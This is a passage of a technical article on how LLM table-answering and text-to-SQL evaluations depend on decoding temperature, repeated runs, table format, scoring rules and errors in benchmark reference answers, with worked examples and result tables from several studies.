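Greedy decoding chooses the more likely opening, which has probability 0.6, and then gives 9, the total without Lambert. But the most likely complete answer, with probability 0.36, lists the riders and gets 15. Across both openings, the probability of getting 15 is 0.57, compared with 0.31 for 9.

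Self-consistency keeps the most common answer, so with enough samples at temperature 1 it would return 15, while greedy decoding would return 9 every time.

### How 55% becomes 100%

When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer because there is only one step. But the score doesn't reflect how much more likely that answer was than the next one.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on every question in a benchmark, and a single wrong answer the other 0.45. Greedy decoding scores 100%, while sampling once per question at temperature 1 scores about 55%. If the two probabilities are swapped, greedy decoding scores zero and sampling scores about 45%.

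| Probability of the right answer | Greedy decoding | One sample | Majority of 5 samples | Majority of 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 45% | 41% | 16% |

The 100% accuracy holds for anyone who uses the same model, prompt and tables at temperature zero, as long as nothing disturbs the scores. The 55% is the accuracy a user can expect at temperature 1, and it also shows that the model barely prefers the right answer. A slightly different prompt or a model update could easily reverse that preference. In this example, lowering the probability of the right answer by 0.10 reduces accuracy by 10 points with sampling and by 100 points with greedy decoding.

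A majority vote approaches the greedy result as the number of samples grows, because both pick the most likely answer. For one-token answers, voting takes many runs to get what greedy decoding gives in one. But a vote split of 56 to 45 also shows the user that the answer is shaky, which greedy decoding does not.

For one-token answers, the greedy score is the share of questions on which the right answer ranks first, and the expected score at temperature 1 is the average probability of the right answer. On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, two models can match on both scores and still behave very differently. One model might give the right answer a probability of 0.55 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest. Another might always answer half the questions correctly and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others. Both models score 50% by either method. If each model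 answers every question twice at temperature 1, the first repeats its answer on about half the questions, and the second does so on all of them.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

In principle, greedy decoding should return the same text every time. On commercial services it often doesn't, and the reason is rounding.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

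*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of the variation between runs at temperature zero to the way servers group requests. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, which can change the answer. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. People often blame the chips instead, because their many cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. The paper explains that this is mostly wrong, since the calculations normally add numbers in a fixed order and give exactly the same result when repeated with exactly the same inputs.

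The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Rounding can change the output only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. A probability lead of 0.55 to 0.45 is normally far too large for rounding to reverse. A one-word lookup answer has few places where a near-tie could occur, but a model that works through a table row by row writes hundreds of tokens and may meet several. After one token changes, everything that follows can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found such differences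 when the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version changed. Reasoning models were especially affected, because small early differences led to different chains of reasoning and sometimes to different accuracy.

Thinking Machines Lab also showed how to prevent the variation. It rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. Users of commercial services can use such a mode only if the provider offers it.

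### Which models still accept a temperature

Many current reasoning models don't let users choose temperature zero at all. The setting remains available for open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. For the main commercial models, the rules vary even within one company:

- Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted other values in the fall of 2026.
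- A developer who tried 0.1 with GPT-5 nano got an error message, printed in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, that allowed only the default value of 1.
- GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is turned off, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum.
- GPT-6 Astra rejects the setting, according to the vendor EvoLink.
- OpenAI's *model guidance* says that reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI has kept the rule it used for GPT-5.2, Sol won't accept a temperature either.

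Some of the strongest models cannot be scored at temperature zero. Each of their answers is one sample from a range of possible answers, so measuring how much they vary requires asking the same question more than once. Comparisons are also uneven when a table of results puts an older model at temperature zero beside a reasoning model at temperature 1.

### Ten runs on an astronomy database

In July 2026, a group of astronomers published one of the few text-to-SQL tests that repeat every question. They had 13 models write queries for ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that sorts alerts about changing objects in the sky. Its database has 25 tables and 304 columns. Most of the questions came from working astronomers, who wanted, for example, all objects that a classifier had labeled as young stars with a probability above 0.7.

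The test set has 32 simple, 10 medium and 10 hard questions. Each model answered all of them ten times. The table shows the average share of queries that returned exactly the right rows, followed by the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points. These results are for the simplest method, in which the model writes one query and cannot revise it.

| Model | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
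| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.4% ± 0 | 16% ± 8.4 | 28% ± 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.4% ± 0 | 40% ± 0 | 20% ± 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% ± 0 | 25% ± 5.3 | 40% ± 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% ± 2.3 | 36% ± 11.7 | 16% ± 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6% ± 1.5 | 30% ± 0 | 40% ± 0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% ± 1.6 | 13% ± 4.8 | 0% ± 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% ± 2.3 | 21% ± 8.8 | 27% ± 4.8 |

The astronomers say they used temperature zero, but this can hardly be true of all 13 models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that GPT-5.2-Codex has no option to turn off reasoning, and GPT-5 belongs to the generation that accepts only the default temperature. The variation in these models' results probably includes ordinary sampling at temperature 1, so the table leaves out the GPT-5 models.

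Scores on simple questions were nearly the same in every run. The older models varied much more on medium and hard questions, and the astronomers point out that longer queries give the output more chances to diverge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard deviation on medium questions was more than one question out of ten. If the questions vary independently, about six of the ten must be right in some runs and wrong in others to produce that much variation. Sonnet 4.5 has the higher average on these questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily beat it in a single run.

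Scores can vary even more when a method has more steps. The astronomers also had the model choose the tables, judge the difficulty and write a plan before writing the query. With this method, Claude 3.7 averaged 23% on medium questions, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points. A run one standard deviation from the average would score about 5% or 41%.

The newer models were more consistent between runs, but a model can get the same questions wrong every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got eight of the ten hard questions wrong in every run, and GPT-4o got all ten wrong in every run. Repeating the questions also doesn't measure how a model would do on other questions. If the ten hard questions were a random sample of what astronomers ask, a score of two out of ten would be consistent with a true accuracy of 6% to 51%. The newest models in the test date from early 2026, so the results don't cover the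 frontier models released since.

### Is zero the best temperature?

Many people choose temperature zero because they expect fewer mistakes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested this with 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The models answered questions about documents that a program had written from a database, so the right answers were known. Many questions required counting or adding up facts from several documents, which resembles work on tables, but the test didn't include tables as such.

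A temperature of zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware, but the differences were usually small. For texts of about 32,000 tokens, accuracy at the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points. The gap was sometimes larger for questions that required counting or combining facts, such as almost 11 points for Qwen2.5-32B.

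Roig also measured how often models invented an answer about something that didn't exist. Temperature zero gave the lowest rate in 42 of the 90 combinations, and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce invention for most models, but these counts are not a reason to avoid zero. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would be best in 22 or 23 combinations, and zero was best in almost twice that many.

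Long inputs are a better reason to use a temperature above zero. At temperature zero, a model that starts repeating itself can get stuck, because repetition remains the most likely continuation. A little randomness helps it escape. With 200,000 tokens of text, GLM 4.7 kept generating until it hit the output limit in 2.59% of answers at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature 1. With 128,000 tokens, the rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 14% at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. Most models rarely or never had this problem at 32,000 tokens, so it matters little for tables of ordinary size.

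Roig's data also show variation at temperature zero. Qwen3-235B invented answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip. That gap is about as large as the typical effect of changing the temperature. Roig tested no commercial models.

### The same table in 35 forms

Repeating an identical prompt can't show whether an answer depends on how the table is written out. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten sets of table tasks, including WikiTableQuestions and TabFact. They wrote each table in seven formats, such as JSON and HTML. Each format had the original table and four altered versions, for example with the rows shuffled or with rows and columns swapped, giving 35 forms of each table. Fourteen models answered about 100 questions from each set in every form, with greedy decoding.

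The study measures robustness by comparing a model's best and worst scores on the same question:

```
robustness = 1 - average of (best score - worst score)
```

A model whose score never changed would get 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest result, 0.70, followed by GPT-4o with 0.69. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest, 0.49. So even for the steadiest model, scores on the best and worst forms of the same table differed by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

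This measure is very strict, because one wrong answer across the 35 forms gives a question the largest possible gap. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each form, independently of the others, it will be right on all 35 only 70% of the time, so its robustness will be 0.70. The study also ran each form only once, on a commercial service, so some of the differences may come from rounding.

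Average scores changed much less. Changing the format moved any one model's overall score by at most 6 points, and no format was best for all models. Shuffling and swapping had no consistent effect either. A user can't avoid the problem by choosing a better format, because models get different questions wrong in different formats.

The choice of format affected which model appeared to be better. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ranked the 14 models using one randomly chosen form at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, where 1 means the rankings are identical and values near 0 mean they barely agree. On FinQA, the questions about financial reports, rankings based on one form had a W of only 0.35. When each ranking used 11 forms, W rose to 0.93. Some of the disagreement between single-form rankings arose because the models had similar scores. On TabFact, for instance, five of them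 scored between 80% and 86%, so a few changed answers could reorder them.

Testing each question in more forms can partly make up for having few questions. Rankings based on 50 questions in two forms were about as consistent as rankings based on 100 questions in one. This helps because a program can rewrite a table, while someone has to write each new question and check its answer. The 14 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive to format.

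### When one run is enough, and what to report otherwise

Greedy decoding needs only one run per question, involves no random draws, and makes results easy to compare across papers that use the same prompts. It is also nearly repeatable for short answers.

Run-to-run variation hardly affects the total score on a large benchmark. Even if a model judged each of TabFact's 12,779 test statements by coin toss, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between runs. On the 52 astronomy questions, the standard deviation would be 7 points. One run is therefore enough to estimate average accuracy on thousands of questions, as long as researchers report which prompt and format they used.

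A single run at temperature zero is not enough to show whether a model would give the same answer on a second attempt. In an invented example, two models answer the same 200 questions five times each. Model A is always right on 140 of them and always wrong on the other 60. Model B has a 70% chance of being right on each question, and each question has only one possible wrong answer.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
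|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 140 | About 34 |
| Chance that two runs give the same answer | 100% | 58% |
| Score after a majority vote of five | 70% | 84% |
| 95% interval for the average score | 64% to 76% | 67% to 73% |

Models A and B would look the same in a single run, but they need different treatment. Asking Model B the same question again would expose many of its mistakes, and a majority vote would correct some of them. Neither method helps with Model A, because it repeats its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that filtering out samples with misread cells can improve voting on WikiTableQuestions.

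A user can measure the agreement rate in the third row on a new table, because it needs no reference answers. High agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, since GPT-4o scored zero on the hard astronomy questions all ten times. Low agreement is more informative, because two different answers to a question with one right answer can't both be correct. For SQL, the comparison should use the query results, not the wording of the queries.

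The interval in the last row comes from averaging each question's score over the five runs and then applying this formula:

```
interval = average ± 1.96 × s / √n
```

Here n is the number of questions, and s is the standard deviation of the per-question averages. A common mistake is to treat five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 separate questions. For Model A, that would narrow the interval to 67–73%, although the extra runs added no information and only more questions can justify a narrower interval.

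A fuller report would therefore give the average over several runs, an interval based on the number of questions, the agreement between runs, and the scores in at least two or three table formats. It would also give the temperature, or note that the model doesn't let users set it. The runs should use the settings people will use in practice. Five runs in each of three formats take 15 times as many model calls as one greedy run, but a team can limit the repeated runs to a random sample of a few hundred questions and run the remaining questions once.

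## What does exact-match scoring mark as wrong?

Exact-match scoring marks wrong any answer that differs from the reference answer, whether the model misread the table or wrote the right value in another way. In TABVERSE, the benchmark by Ahsan and colleagues, about one in five of GPT-5.2's failed answers on text tables contained the reference answer. On questions about row and column numbers, many failures came from confusion over whether the header counts as a row. Looser scoring accepts more right answers but also some wrong ones.

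### Six kinds of failure

All of these answers about the cyclist table fail exact match:

| Kind of failure | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Which team did Garnier ride for? | Corvo | Alto |
| Right content in another form | How many races did Peeters win? | 3 | three |
| Extra words | Which team did Garnier ride for? | Corvo | Corvo, in 2021 |
| Incomplete list | Which riders are French? | Moreau, Garnier, Lambert | Moreau, Garnier |
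| Reordered list | What is in Garnier's row? | Garnier, France, Corvo, 2021, 5 | Garnier, Corvo, France, 2021, 5 |
| Different convention | Where is "Corvo"? | Row 3, column 2 | Row 4, column 3 |

Only "Alto" and the list without Lambert are clearly mistakes in reading the table. The model's answer and the reference answer for the position of "Corvo" describe the same cell, but the reference answer counts from zero and leaves out the header, while the model counted from one.

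Light clean-up before scoring can keep some correct answers from being marked wrong. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of "Jan 1" and "01-01", which match only if a program first converts both to one form. It also warns that research groups use different clean-up rules, which makes their scores hard to compare. Clean-up can also cause errors. For example, a program that splits lists at commas will turn "Washington, D.C." into two items.

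Ahsan and colleagues found failures of most of these kinds when they inspected models' answers, but they don't report how common each one was.

### The same 700 questions in text and pictures

TABVERSE, released by Ahsan and colleagues in June 2026, draws 700 questions about 629 tables from five older collections, including TabFact and WikiTableQuestions. Models received each table as HTML, LaTeX or Markdown text, or as a picture made from one of these. The prompt asked for the answer alone, and all models ran at temperature zero. GPT-5.2 accepts that setting only with its reasoning turned off, so its scores don't show how well it answers when it reasons first.

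Besides exact match, the study reports a relaxed score, which accepts a longer response if the reference answer appears in it as a complete phrase. These are averages over the three text formats:

| Model | Exact match | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.7% | 61.6% |
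| Qwen3-VL-30B | 42.9% | 62.2% |
| TAMA-Qwen3 | 19.4% | 52.8% |

The format made almost no difference to the top two models' scores. GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%. On pictures, GPT-5.2 averaged 55.1% and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 65.3%.

The scoring rule changed the order of the other models. Qwen3-VL-30B was ten points behind the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B under exact match but almost four points ahead under relaxed match. TAMA-Qwen3, which has extra training on tables, scored 33 points higher under relaxed match than under exact match. Its exact-match score was close to the 14% that a model would get by guessing on the 200 true-or-false questions and getting all the others wrong.

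The scoring rule also affected how the table formats compared. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 45.3% with HTML and 39.7% with Markdown under exact match, but 62.9% and 63.0% under relaxed match. The model apparently read both formats equally well but added more words to its answers when the table was in Markdown.

The scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also depend on how Ahsan and colleagues chose the questions, because they used only these two models to choose them. Both models first answered every candidate question on three pictures of its table, giving six answers per question. The researchers labeled a question "hard" if at most three of the six were right, and then picked 350 hard and 350 easy questions. If the picture scores come from the same answers, the two models' average can't exceed 75%, because at most half of their answers to the hard questions can be right. Their scores are therefore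 a poor guide to how they would do on ordinary questions.

In June 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard listed only the paper's 17 models, which include no frontier models from late 2026. The leaderboard is run by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where most of the team works.

### Row and column numbers in text tables

TABVERSE also has ten tasks on table structure, adapted from those of Sui and colleagues. These are exact-match scores on six of them, with tables as text:

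| Task | GPT-5.2: HTML | LaTeX | Markdown | Gemini 3 Flash: HTML | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position of a value | 53.3% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 16.9% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| Give the value at a position | 86.0% | 17.2% | 34.8% | 79.0% | 19.4% | 67.1% |
| List a row's values, given its number | 84.4% | 3.5% | 25.1% | 59.9% | 5.9% | 49.8% |
| Name a column, given its number | 94.8% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
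| Count the rows | 97.3% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
| Count the rows and the columns | 98.4% | 29.3% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 8.9% | 75.8% |

The prompts and the reference answers number rows differently, so scores as low as 3.5% may not mean that the models can't find a row at all. In the prompts for positions, the top-left cell is 0|0, with the row number before the bar. The top-left cell of the cyclist table is the header "Rider", so "Corvo" is at 4|2. The reference answers don't count the header row, which puts "Corvo" at 3|2. A model that follows the prompt literally will always be one row off. Asked for the value at 3|2, it will return Peeters's team, "Alto", instead of "Corvo".

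This mismatch fits the scores well. Both models almost always named the right column from its number, so they can count from zero. With LaTeX tables, GPT-5.2 got the number of rows right 84% of the time when asked only about rows, and it always got the number of columns right. When one question asked for both numbers, it was right only 29% of the time. It could evidently count the rows, and it probably included the header more often when asked for both. In an example of this error from Ahsan and colleagues, the reference is 10 rows and 3 columns and the model answers 11 and 3.

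Models may have gotten many more row numbers right in HTML because it has a tag for header cells, while in LaTeX the header is usually just the first row.

Exact-match scoring can also mark a correct position wrong when a value repeats. "Alto" appears in three rows of the cyclist table, but the reference answer is the position of one particular cell, so a model that gives the position of another "Alto" fails. The table has 30 cells below the header and 22 different values. If there were one question for each cell, a model that read the table perfectly and chose at random among repeats would average 22/30, or 73%. Questions that give a position and ask for the value don't have this problem, which may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.2's 53% on finding positions and 86% on reading values in HTML tables.

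### The same tasks on pictures

On pictures of tables, GPT-5.2 gave the exact position of a value only about 3% of the time. Ahsan and colleagues also report field accuracy, which gives credit for each correct part of an answer:

```
field accuracy = correct parts in the right place / parts in the reference answer
```

Partial-credit scoring gives the answer 4|2 half a point if the reference answer is 3|2. GPT-5.2 scored about 45% by this measure, 42 points higher than under exact-match scoring. The increase comes entirely from answers with exactly one correct number, which earn half a point each, so about 84% of its answers were of this kind. Another 3% had both numbers right, and 13% had neither.

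The correct number was probably the column number in most cases, since on pictures GPT-5.2 named the right column from its number 95% of the time. Ahsan and colleagues found that wrong row numbers were often one too high, which would happen if the model counted the header as a row. If counting the header explains all of the 84%, GPT-5.2 found 87% of the values, but it found far fewer if many of its row numbers were off by more than one.

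Gemini 3 Flash almost certainly included the header in its row count when tables were shown as pictures. It gave the right number of rows for 0.5% to 6.5% of the pictures, depending on their style, compared with at least 90% of the text tables. A model that was just bad at counting would be right more often by chance.

Smaller models can also score much lower on pictures than on text. On finding positions, Gemma 3 27B scored 45% with HTML and 23% with pictures made from that HTML, while InternVL3.5-14B scored 51% with HTML and 16% with pictures.

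To test the effect of the instructions, Ahsan and colleagues removed the wording about headers and counting from zero. The scores without the instructions below are calculated from the differences they report, averaged over the three styles of picture:

| Task on pictures | GPT-5.2, without instructions | GPT-5.2, with instructions | Gemini 3 Flash, without instructions | Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions |
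|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first cell | 11% | 95% | 1% | 96% |
| Give the value at a position | 71% | 19% | 30% | 15% |
| Give the position of a value | 2% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

On questions about the first cell, telling GPT-5.2 to leave out the headers raised its score by 84 points. Without that instruction, the model presumably gave the header in the corner, which is a reasonable answer.

When questions asked for the value at a given position in a table, telling GPT-5.2 that numbering starts at zero in the top-left corner lowered its score by 53 points, probably because it then counted the header as row 0. The reference answers leave out the header and number the rows below it from zero, as data software such as pandas usually does. Without the instruction, the model may have done the same.

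GPT-5.2 could therefore find at least 71% of the cells. Of the 81 points it lost with the instruction, 53 came from the convention, and the other 29 include any real failures to locate a cell. The experiment can't separate the two causes for the task of giving a value's position, because GPT-5.2 scored close to zero with both prompts. Without the instruction, it may have counted from one.

People have trouble with numbered positions too. In *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?* (2025), participants who wrote code to select cells often missed the last row or column, or started in the wrong place. They did better with spreadsheet-style references. If the cyclist table is in a spreadsheet with its header in row 1, "Corvo" is in cell C5, and nobody has to decide whether to count the header. TABVERSE didn't test this notation.

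### The case for strict scoring

Ahsan and colleagues chose exact match as the main score to measure whether a program could use the output directly. A program written to read `3|2` can't use "Row = 3, Col = 2" without additional code. They applied the same clean-up to every model and accepted that this would undercount correct answers from models that don't follow the requested format.

Exact-match scoring can mark an answer wrong for its format even when its content is right. InternVL3.5-30B, reading HTML text, found the first cell of the table 92% of the time and the last cell 76% of the time, but it scored zero when the prompt asked for both cells with a bar between them. Failing badly formatted answers makes sense for a developer who needs that format and can't use them otherwise, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how well the model reads tables.

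The argument is weaker for the header. If the model counted the header as a row and the program didn't, the program would fetch the wrong row. But the developer would soon notice that every row number was off by one, and could fix this by stating clearly whether the header counts.

Developers can also write code to repair minor formatting errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested recent frontier models on linguistics puzzles that require several answers in a fixed order, so one missing line can make all the later answers count as wrong. Simple repairs, such as removing item labels, raised the score of a Claude Opus model from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. The higher score is more realistic for a system that would include such repairs anyway.

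### What relaxed matching lets through

A relaxed match, which checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response, accepts "Corvo, in 2021". But it also accepts a response that mentions the right answer and rejects it. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes when the reference answer is Edward Hopper. On the cyclist table, "Alto, Borea or Corvo" would also pass for any question about a rider's team.

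*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) accepts an answer only if it is at most five times as long as the reference answer or at most fifteen tokens longer, whichever allows more. This limit stops a model from passing by copying out a whole passage, but a list of three team names is still short enough to pass.

Short reference answers make accidental matches more likely. In TABVERSE, the reference answer to each true-or-false question is 1 or 0. A long response can contain "1" for some other reason, such as a row number, so part of TAMA-Qwen3's 33-point gain may come from accidental matches.

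Rules for finding the answer in a long response can also pick the wrong part of the response. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same solutions to math problems. A strict rule that looked for a fixed marker before the final answer counted 1,159 solutions as correct. Taking the last number in the response counted 1,192. A looser set of patterns counted 720, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

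Such differences can look like progress when researchers compare a model before and after training. In *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), one scoring program found an answer in 80.4% of the original model's responses and 99.8% of the trained model's, and it measured a 14.2-point gain in accuracy. A program that recognized more ways of writing the answer measured a gain of 3.8 points, so most of the apparent improvement was in how the model wrote its answers. The study didn't test models on tables, but the same effect could inflate reported gains from training on table tasks.

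Relaxed matching makes little difference when the answer is a count, because a wrong number is wrong however it is worded. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) scored information that models extracted from research papers under strict, medium and lenient rules. For open-ended descriptions, the average F1 score rose from 20.7 to 71.3. For final answers such as counts and filtered lists, the scores stayed the same, at 39.0 on one set of tasks and 2.3 on another.

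### What credit by field lets through

Field accuracy distinguishes a nearly right answer from a completely wrong one, but it also gives credit to unusable answers. A model that always finds the right column and never the right row scores 50% on positions without locating a single cell. Random guessing also scores higher on field accuracy than on exact match. On the cyclist table, a random guess gets both the row and column right 3% of the time, but its expected field accuracy is 18%.

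The measure requires values to be in the right order, so a small formatting change can lose all the credit. If a model writes an extra bar before Garnier's row, every value can move one place to the right and be marked wrong. Ahsan and colleagues therefore also tried giving credit for each correct part wherever it appears in the answer. This method ignores the extra bar, but it gives full marks to 2|3 when the reference answer is 3|2.

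The choice between these measures can change which model looks better. On the structure tasks with HTML text, the two InternVL models scored as follows:

| Measure | InternVL3.5-14B | InternVL3.5-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 53.9% | 46.9% |
| Credit for each part in the right place | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Credit for each part anywhere | 67.5% | 72.0% |

*SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark on finding patterns in tables, grades an incomplete list as "partial" and counts only fully correct answers toward accuracy. It accepts numbers within 5% of the correct answer. That is reasonable for an average, but for years it would accept 2019, or any other year in the cyclist table, when the correct answer is 2021.

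### What a judge model lets through

A judge model can recognize that "three" and "3" are the same answer and can handle answers with several parts. In *SciTaRC*, for example, a correct answer in full sentences can fail exact match because the reference answer is a short list. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and compared its verdicts with their own on 245 questions. The verdicts matched for 97.6% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.5% of those from Llama 3 8B. Wolff and Hulsebos also found a judge model reliable for marking free-form answers about tables.

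Judge models differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On questions about several tables, the Gemini 2.0 Flash judge in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) rejected eight correct answers and accepted one wrong answer. Small judges seem more lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B accepted a wrong answer in 60–65% of their errors on math and general reasoning.

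Asking a judge to give credit part by part doesn't remove this leniency. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers, each against a checklist of ten elements. It credited 10.4% of the missing elements and failed to credit only 0.1% of those present. A judge with the same tendency would sometimes give full marks to a list of French riders that leaves out Lambert.

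Judges are most reliable when the answer is a single number. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses math problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, a GPT-5 judge and fixed rules gave the same verdict on 99.31% of responses with whole-number answers. The rules could find a final answer in only 74% of the responses, so the judge helped mainly by marking the rest.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that a judge's high agreement with people can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with a careful human marker 80% of the time. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts is more informative.

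Some studies use a judge only to recheck answers that fail exact match. Yang and colleagues did this in *TableVista*, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. This takes fewer calls to the judge than checking every answer, but the judge can only raise a model's score, so any wrong answer it accepts inflates that score.

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) measured how much the scoring method can matter, using 12 models and 406 questions about Indian financial rules. The questions were about passages of text, not tables. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under a fairly strict text match, which marked 99 of its answers wrong. Phi-4 mini, a small judge from a different model family, rechecked those answers and accepted 93 of them, which moved the DeepSeek model into a tie for first place. When the judge also rechecked the answers that had passed the text match, the DeepSeek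 model came seventh.

Only one of the 12 models had the same rank under strict matching as under the judge alone. The models had different limits on answer length, which may explain some of the changes in rank. The judge, Phi-4 mini, is also far from ideal. It agreed with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on only 80% of the 874 answers that both marked.

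## How many recorded failures are errors in the benchmark itself?

A wrong reference query can make a correct answer count as a failure, no matter how carefully researchers compare the results. Studies that recheck text-to-SQL failures imply that about 30% to 75% of those failures are acceptable answers. The range is wide partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a benchmark error. Most of this work concerns BIRD, where wrong references have also changed which system ranks first and what models learn in training.

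### A question about grades 1 through 12

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev (a 498-question subset of BIRD's development set) and Spider 2.0-Snow, and sorted the errors into four patterns. The percentages are shares of the faulty questions and add up to more than 100% because one question can have several errors.

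| Error pattern | Example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | The question excludes the two limits of a range, but the query uses BETWEEN, which includes them | 29% | 49% |
| The query misreads the data | The query treats school districts as schools | 58% | 58% |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | The query leaves out racing drivers who finished a lap or more behind the leader | 11% | 12% |
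| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 30% | 24% |

One example of wrong domain knowledge is a question about which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 through 12. BIRD's hint says that this means "K-12", so the reference query sorts schools by K-12 enrollment. In simplified form:

```
SELECT School
FROM schools_with_enrollment
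WHERE DOC = 31            -- state special schools
ORDER BY "Enrollment (K-12)" DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

K-12 includes kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could wrongly rank first. But a model that follows the hint will write the same faulty query and pass, so an error in a benchmark doesn't always produce a recorded failure.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes two corrected versions of Mini-Dev that treat this question differently. Arcwise-Plat-Full changes the question to ask about K-12 and removes the hint. Arcwise-Plat-SQL keeps the question and hint and corrects only the query, so the expected answer still counts kindergarten. Both versions filter out rows without a school name, because the table also contains districts.

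### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and Zhu first used an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 to check each question. The agent could query the database for up to 30 rounds before reporting possible errors. Two researchers independently checked every question the agent had flagged, and all four team members discussed any disagreements. The team then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For Mini-Dev, they also added 161 faulty questions that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

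The agent flagged 274 of the 498 Mini-Dev questions, and the researchers confirmed 228 of them. The agent had missed 23 questions on Arcwise's list, which brought the total to 251. The final count was 263, or 52.8%, so the search for repeated mistakes added only about 12.

Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions, but only 121 had public reference queries. Jin, Choi and colleagues found errors in 76 of those 121 (62.8%). In one, the query swaps latitude and longitude. In seven others, a model can pass only if it removes quotation marks from the output, a step the question doesn't specify. An earlier version of the study reported errors in 80 (66.1%), so the count depends somewhat on judgment. The maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the researchers had taken their copy, so the current rate may be lower.

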